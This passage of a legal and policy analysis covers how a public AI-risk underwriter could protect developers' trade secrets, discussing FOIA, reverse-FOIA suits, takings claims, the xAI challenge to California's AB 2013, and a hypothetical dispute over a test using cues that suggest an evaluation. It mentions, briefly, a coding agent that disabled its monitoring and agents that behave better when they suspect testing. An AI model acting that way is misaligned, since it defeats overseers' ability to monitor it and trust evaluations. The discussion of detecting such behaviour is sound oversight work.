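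A developer's quarterly reports could also leak information. If they showed what it paid for cover, outsiders could infer the underwriter's estimate of the chance of disaster, and the date of an increase might point to a particular incident. Changing premiums only at the annual renewal would hide the date. But if the underwriter found halfway through the year that a developer's annual premium should rise from $40 million to $200 million, it would forgo $80 million by waiting for the renewal.

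The source of a safety warning is the hardest to hide. If the underwriter told four of its five developers about a flaw in software that they all used, those four would know that the fifth had reported it. If it warned all five, each recipient would have to guess which of the other four had reported the flaw. The underwriter could hide the source better by waiting until it had several warnings to send together, but the developers' customers would keep running the flawed software in the meantime.

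## Resolving trade-secret disputes with the government

If the underwriter is about to reveal a developer's trade secret and the developer finds out in time, it can ask a court to stop the release. After the release, the developer can usually only ask for money. Stopping the release is worth much more because a court can't undo a rival's knowledge of a training method.

### Notice and a chance to object

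Suppose a journalist asks the underwriter for a report that a developer marked as confidential, about a coding agent that disabled its monitoring. Executive Order 12600 (Reagan Library, 1987) would require the underwriter, once it decided that it might have to release the report, to notify the developer and allow a reasonable time for objections. If the underwriter rejected the objections, it would have to explain why in writing a reasonable number of days before the release.

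The order leaves each agency to decide what is reasonable. When the NRC adopted its procedure in 2005, it gave companies 30 days to object and normally waited another 30 days after its decision before releasing the information, according to its Federal Register notice. It refused to add an internal appeal, but promised to leave companies enough time to sue. On that timetable, an underwriter that notified the developer on March 10 would receive any objections by April 9. If the underwriter rejected them on April 20, the developer would have until May 20 to get a court order blocking the release.

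FOIA's deadline of 20 working days would pass in late March, so the journalist could sue before the developer had finished writing its objections. The underwriter would have to tell the developer promptly about the lawsuit. The developer could then ask to join it, as the grocers' association did in the food-stamp case.

An agency can skip the notice if it plans to withhold the record, if the information is already public or if another law requires disclosure. It can generally skip the notice too if the developer had a chance to mark the record and didn't. The order gives companies no right they can enforce in court, but an agency that turns it into regulations generally has to follow those regulations. The FDIC proposed regulations to match the order more closely in its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Disclosure of Information* (2026).

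The order applies only when someone files a FOIA request. In September 2025, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published 89 letters explaining what was wrong with pending or withdrawn drug applications. The Congressional Research Service's *Vanda Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. United States* (2026) reports that an anonymous drug company petitioned the FDA in April 2026 for notice and a chance to respond before the agency published more letters. A backstop statute should require the underwriter to notify a developer before showing its secrets to any outsider, with an exception for urgent safety warnings.

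### Chrysler v. Brown and the reverse-FOIA suit

In the 1970s the carmaker Chrysler, a federal contractor, had to give the government reports on its hiring of women and minorities. When the government decided to release them under FOIA, Chrysler sued to block the release. The Supreme Court decided the case, *Chrysler v. Brown*, in 1979.

The Court held that Chrysler couldn't sue under FOIA itself, because the exemptions don't require an agency to withhold anything. Chrysler also couldn't sue under the Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. § 1905, *Disclosure of confidential information generally*). This criminal law forbids federal officials to reveal business information they learn at work "to any extent not authorized by law". An official who breaks it can lose their job and go to prison, but only the Justice Department can prosecute, and it also defends agencies when companies sue them.

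Companies can still use the Trade Secrets Act indirectly. The Administrative Procedure Act lets a court set aside an agency's decision that is arbitrary or contrary to law, including a decision to release information in violation of the Trade Secrets Act. A lawsuit on this basis is called a reverse-FOIA suit.

Chrysler's case also limited what counts as authorization. The Labor Department had rules permitting the release, but the Court held that those rules didn't count because they lacked a sufficient basis in a statute and the department hadn't asked for public comment. An underwriter therefore couldn't authorize itself to publish developers' secrets just by writing a disclosure rule. It would need authority from Congress, such as the NRC claims under the Atomic Energy Act.

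The Department of Justice's *Business Confidentiality After Chrysler* (1980) warned that the *Chrysler* ruling had left several crucial issues undecided, including how much the Trade Secrets Act covers. In 1987 the D.C. Circuit held that the Act covers at least everything in Exemption 4. So if the underwriter agrees that a record is confidential commercial information, it usually can't release the record without other legal authority.

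A reverse-FOIA suit is still hard to win. According to the Department of Justice's *Reverse FOIA*, the company must show why the record should stay secret, and the judge normally looks only at the evidence the agency had when it decided. Several judges have refused to read sworn statements that a company produced only after it sued. The developer must therefore make its whole case during the objection period.

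Courts also defer to the agency's predictions. Suppose the developer predicts that publishing an 8 percent failure rate would drive customers to its rivals, and the underwriter predicts that it wouldn't, because customers already expect AI agents to fail sometimes. If both predictions are equally plausible, the court accepts the underwriter's.

An agency can lose if it ignores the company's evidence. In 1995, a judge permanently barred NASA from releasing information that the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas wanted kept confidential, and refused to give the agency another chance to justify the release. Other courts have sent the decision back to the agency for a better explanation. Judges also vary in how much they defer to agencies. In a 2004 case about the release of Air Force contract information, Merrick Garland, then an appeals judge, complained that his colleagues had blocked part of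 the release based on an economic theory they had invented.

The developer also has only a short time to sue to block the release. A court won't hear the case until the agency has made a final decision to release the record, and it can't prevent the disclosure once the agency has released it. The case also ends if the requester withdraws the request.

### Asking for money afterward

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. Trade secrets count as property, and the government's disclosure of one can be a regulatory taking, which is government action short of seizure that deprives an owner of property. Courts usually decide whether the government has to pay by considering the economic damage, the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested, and the character of the government's action. Companies bring these claims in the U.S.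 Court of Federal Claims, generally within six years.

Vanda Pharmaceuticals brought a takings claim in 2023, accusing the FDA of revealing details of two of its drugs to makers of generic versions. The government argued that any disclosure would have been illegal, and that an illegal act by an official can't be a taking. In *Vanda Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. United States*, Bonilla (2024) let the claim continue because an official can break the law while doing an authorized job. The FDA was authorized to review drug applications, even if its reviewers disclosed too much while doing so.

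An underwriter that mistakenly released a training recipe in response to a FOIA request would also be doing its job. If an employee sold the recipe to a rival, the developer would probably have no takings claim, because the employee would not be doing the underwriter's work. A takings claim would be even weaker if outside hackers stole the recipe, because the government would not have chosen to reveal anything.

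A contract claim depends on what the underwriter promised. Vanda argued that the FDA had made an implied contract to keep its applications secret. It relied on *Airborne Data v. United States* (1983), in which an agency used a company's unsolicited proposal, marked as confidential, to seek bids from others. The courts found that the agency had broken an implied contract. Bonilla rejected the comparison because Vanda was applying for an approval that the law required, not offering to do business with the government.

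A written cover agreement would avoid most of that difficulty. But a developer whose application was rejected would have no such agreement, so the application form should contain its own binding promise of secrecy. That promise would matter even more if cover were compulsory, because a court might then treat the application like Vanda's.

The official who signs also needs authority to make the promise. A local agent told an Idaho farmer named Merrill that his replanted wheat qualified for federal crop insurance, but the regulations excluded it, and in 1947 the Supreme Court held that the government didn't have to pay. Similarly, an inspector's assurance to a developer that nobody else will read a document may not bind the underwriter.

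Suits for other wrongs face more obstacles. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue over harm that federal employees cause in the course of their work, if state law would make a private person liable. It doesn't cover decisions where officials can use policy judgment, which could include how much to spend on computer security. But in 2005, the D.C. Circuit ruled that a small drug company could sue under the act after the FDA posted the company's manufacturing secrets on its website, because officials had no discretion to reveal trade secrets.

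The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets an owner sue people and companies that misuse its secrets. It exempts otherwise lawful government activity and doesn't clearly waive the federal government's immunity from damages. Under the Act, a developer could sue a thief or a rival that knowingly bought stolen secrets, but probably not the underwriter.

The table gives a rough estimate of how each claim against the underwriter would fare.

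| What happened | Takings claim | Contract claim | Tort claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The underwriter deliberately released a record, wrongly believing that the law allowed it | Possible, if the underwriter had promised secrecy | Strong, if the agreement promised secrecy | Possible |
| An analyst emailed a file to the wrong address | Weak, because nobody meant to release it | Strong, if the agreement covers accidents | Possible |
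| An employee stole a file and sold it | Very weak | Depends on the wording | Weak, because theft is not part of the job |
| Hackers stole a file | Very weak | Good only if the agreement set a security standard or a fixed payment | Weak, if the failure resulted from a policy choice |

A developer that worries mainly about hackers should therefore negotiate a specific promise about security, because the Constitution probably won't help it.

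### Monsanto's three periods

*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) is the leading case on trade secrets that companies give to the government. Monsanto, a pesticide maker, had to submit safety data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it could sell its products. It said the data had cost more than $23.6 million to develop. Congress had changed the secrecy rules twice, so the Supreme Court ruled separately on each period.

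| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the pesticide law provided | Whether release or use would be a taking | Equivalent in a backstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | Nothing about secrecy | No | An application form that makes no promise |
| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | Companies could mark trade secrets, which the EPA could not publish or use for a rival's application without permission | Yes, if the EPA broke that promise and the company was left without adequate payment | A written promise of secrecy and limited use |
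| After September 30, 1978 | The EPA could publish safety data, and could use data for rivals' applications after any period of exclusive use, with payment for a set number of years | No | A statute that announces in advance what the underwriter will publish or reuse |

The middle period shows the value of an explicit promise. Monsanto could reasonably expect the EPA to keep it, so breaking it would deprive the company of something it had relied on. After 1978, Monsanto knew the new terms and still chose to submit data in return for the right to sell its pesticides.

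The first period should worry developers. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor thought that the Trade Secrets Act already gave Monsanto good reason to expect secrecy. The majority disagreed, because the act allows any disclosure that another law authorizes. A developer that relied only on the act might therefore have no claim if Congress later authorized publication.

Suppose a developer submits a training recipe worth $60 million in 2027, and its value falls to $10 million when the underwriter publishes it in 2030. The developer could seek about $50 million if the 2027 application form promised secrecy, but might get nothing if the form made no promise. Congress could also change the rules in 2029 for later submissions without owing compensation, as the Congressional Research Service has noted about drugs. The underwriter should therefore record which promise applied when it received each document.

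Monsanto also asked the courts to block the EPA from using or publishing its data. The Supreme Court refused because the company could seek compensation afterward. A takings claim is therefore a poor substitute for notice and a reverse-FOIA suit.

### Whether a developer would be trading secrets for cover

The ruling on the third period treated permission to sell a pesticide as a benefit that Monsanto could accept in exchange for giving up secrecy. If insurance is also such a benefit, Congress could require developers who want cover to let the underwriter publish some of their secrets.

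Massachusetts made a similar argument for a law that required tobacco companies to list each cigarette brand's ingredients in order of quantity. The state planned to publish the lists if that might improve public health. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the federal appeals court in Boston struck down the requirement as an unconstitutional taking, although the judges in the majority gave different reasons. According to the lead opinion, letting companies sell a legal product wasn't a special benefit for which the state could demand their trade secrets.

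The Supreme Court reached a similar conclusion about raisins in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). To keep prices up, the government could order raisin producers to set aside part of their crop for it, and one year it required 47 percent. The government argued that producers accepted this by choosing to sell raisins. The Court replied that selling produce is not a special government benefit. It distinguished Monsanto's case because that case concerned safety information about dangerous pesticides.

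Optional cover under a public backstop looks more like a benefit than any of these. A developer that declined it could keep selling its models and would lose only a government promise that private insurers don't offer. Courts would probably accept a disclosure condition tied to the insured risk, such as letting the underwriter publish a safeguard's failure rate once the developer has repaired it. A demand to publish the whole training recipe would be harder to defend, because taxpayers can judge the risk without it.

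If the law required insurance before a developer could release a model, the developer would be giving up its secrets for permission to sell. The developer would compare its models to raisins or cigarettes, and the government would compare them to pesticides. The government's comparison is reasonable for a model that could help someone attack a power grid, but weaker for one that mostly writes marketing copy. Danger alone may not be enough, because cigarettes are dangerous too and the Massachusetts law still failed.

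Even with compulsory cover, the risk of a taking would be small if the underwriter only read the developer's secrets and kept them confidential, because the secrets would keep nearly all their value. Congress could therefore avoid most of this argument by requiring developers to disclose trade secrets to the underwriter without authorizing anyone to publish them.

### xAI's challenge in California

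A case before the federal appeals court in San Francisco could clarify how these rules apply to AI. California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. The summary must address 12 topics, including the datasets' sources and sizes, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and how it cleaned them. Developers don't have to publish their model weights or the datasets themselves.

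xAI sued over California's AI training data disclosure law on December 29, 2025, and in January asked for an order blocking the law while the case continued. It called the law "a trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (quoted in Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*). It argued that the law takes its property without payment, forces it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and violates its right to due process. According to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law*, xAI warned that rivals could use the sources, sizes and cleaning methods of its datasets to copy its training strategy.

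Judge Jesus Bernal refused the order on March 4, 2026. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* explains that he accepted that training datasets could be trade secrets, but found that xAI hadn't shown how its own differed from its competitors' in ways that deserved protection. The article also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries. This weakens xAI's claim that compliance necessarily reveals secrets, although a company with an unusual dataset might have more to protect.

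Bernal found that the law probably didn't violate the First Amendment, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). He treated the summaries as commercial information that helps customers choose between models.

The ruling did not finally decide whether the law is constitutional. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes Bernal as writing that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits". xAI needed to show a likelihood of success, which is a higher standard.

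xAI appealed, and three judges heard the case on November 18, 2026. They seemed skeptical of its arguments and mentioned recent rulings that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, reports Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The court had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

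AB 2013 also covers models that developers released before the legislature passed it, so timing matters here as it did for Monsanto. But unlike Monsanto, xAI had not given its data to the government, and California had never promised to keep the data secret. The Massachusetts cigarette case is therefore a closer precedent on this point than any of the three periods in Monsanto, although it doesn't bind judges in California.

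To avoid the weakness of xAI's evidence, a developer in a dispute with the underwriter would need to name the particular dataset or method, explain what competitors do differently, and estimate what they would save by copying it.

### When one developer's test becomes a rival's condition

Suppose two developers, Aster and Briar, insure their coding agents. Aster has a test for whether an agent behaves better when it suspects it is being tested. The test gives the agent each task twice, once in a realistic setting and once with a small cue that suggests a test, such as an oddly named file. Aster spent five months and $20 million finding 200 cues that agents notice.

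Aster gives the underwriter the full method in 2027. A year later, the underwriter tells Briar that it will renew cover only if Briar runs paired tasks with 40 listed cues and the agent's failure rate differs by less than two percentage points. An engineer who moves from Briar to Aster mentions the condition, and Aster recognizes 38 of the 40 cues.

Vanda's dispute with the FDA is the closest real case. The FDA proposed how fast Vanda's tablets should dissolve, Vanda accepted, and the FDA later recommended the same rate to generic manufacturers. FDA reviewers' notes showed that they had checked Vanda's file first. The Congressional Research Service reports that the government won in January 2025 because the FDA had come up with the rate itself and Vanda had already published the other details in a patent application. Vanda appealed, and the case was still pending in late November 2026.

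By the same reasoning, Aster would lose its claim to the two-point limit if the underwriter had suggested that number while negotiating Aster's cover, and its claim to the paired tasks if Aster had described them in a published paper. If both had happened, Aster would be left with only its claim to the list of cues.

Aster would have to prove that it had kept the list secret, that the list was valuable because it was secret, and that the underwriter had copied the cues from Aster's file. The overlap of 38 cues and an access log showing that the analyst who wrote Briar's condition had opened Aster's file the day before would both be strong evidence of copying. For a contract claim, Aster would also need a clause that barred the underwriter from using its methods for anyone else. The Trade Secrets Act would help less, because it restricts what officials disclose rather than how they use information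 inside the agency.

The underwriter could answer that a contractor found the cues independently, but it would need dated records to be convincing. It could also argue that the agreement allowed the use, or that an underwriter has to set similar conditions for similar agents. Bonilla raised that last concern in Vanda's case. If every standard that one company adopted became its property, an agency could not hold the next company to it.

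The size of Aster's loss could decide which claim was worth bringing. Suppose the list was worth $30 million while Aster alone had it, and $22 million after Briar received it, because the other three developers still didn't know the cues. Aster would have lost about 27 percent of the list's value, and courts rarely find a regulatory taking when an owner keeps most of its property's value. Under a contract, Aster could claim the $8 million if it could prove the loss.

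Briar received the cues innocently, but it would also have a problem once Aster complained, because it would then know that they might be stolen. Aster might sue it under the Defend Trade Secrets Act if it kept using them, but stopping would break a condition of its insurance cover.

Aster might also learn about the condition too late. One of Vanda's claims failed because Vanda sued more than six years after the alleged disclosure, though it said it had learned of the disclosure only days before suing. The judge thought Vanda could have asked sooner, since the FDA's letters had been available to the public once the agency approved the generic drug. Aster would have a better excuse because Briar's insurance terms would be confidential, but a contract requiring the underwriter to tell Aster about the condition would be safer.

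Several contract terms could have prevented the dispute:

- A schedule lists the methods that the developer claims as secrets, and the underwriter records any standard that it proposed itself.
- The underwriter may use those methods only to assess and price the developer that supplied them, apart from urgent safety warnings.
- Conditions for other developers describe the result they must achieve and leave them to choose the test.
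- Before the underwriter imposes a specific test, it writes down where the test came from and checks it against the schedules.
- If the test resembles a listed method, the underwriter notifies the owner, and a neutral expert decides within 30 days whether it may go ahead.
- The underwriter pays a fixed amount, based on a reasonable estimate of the loss, if it breaks these terms.

The third term would usually be enough. The underwriter could have told Briar to show that its agent behaves the same way whether or not it suspects it is being tested. Briar would then have had to find its own cues. Separate teams for rival developers would also have made accidental copying less likely.

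However, Briar might design a worse test, and its customers would bear the risk. If Aster's cues are the best way to catch a deceptive agent, the underwriter has good reason to want every developer to use them. The pesticide law offers a solution. It lets the EPA rely on one company's data for another's application as long as the second company offers to pay, and it sends disagreements over the price to arbitration. If the five developers shared Aster's $20 million cost equally, the other four would pay $4 million each. Aster would recover $16 million, and the underwriter could use the same cues to test all five agents.
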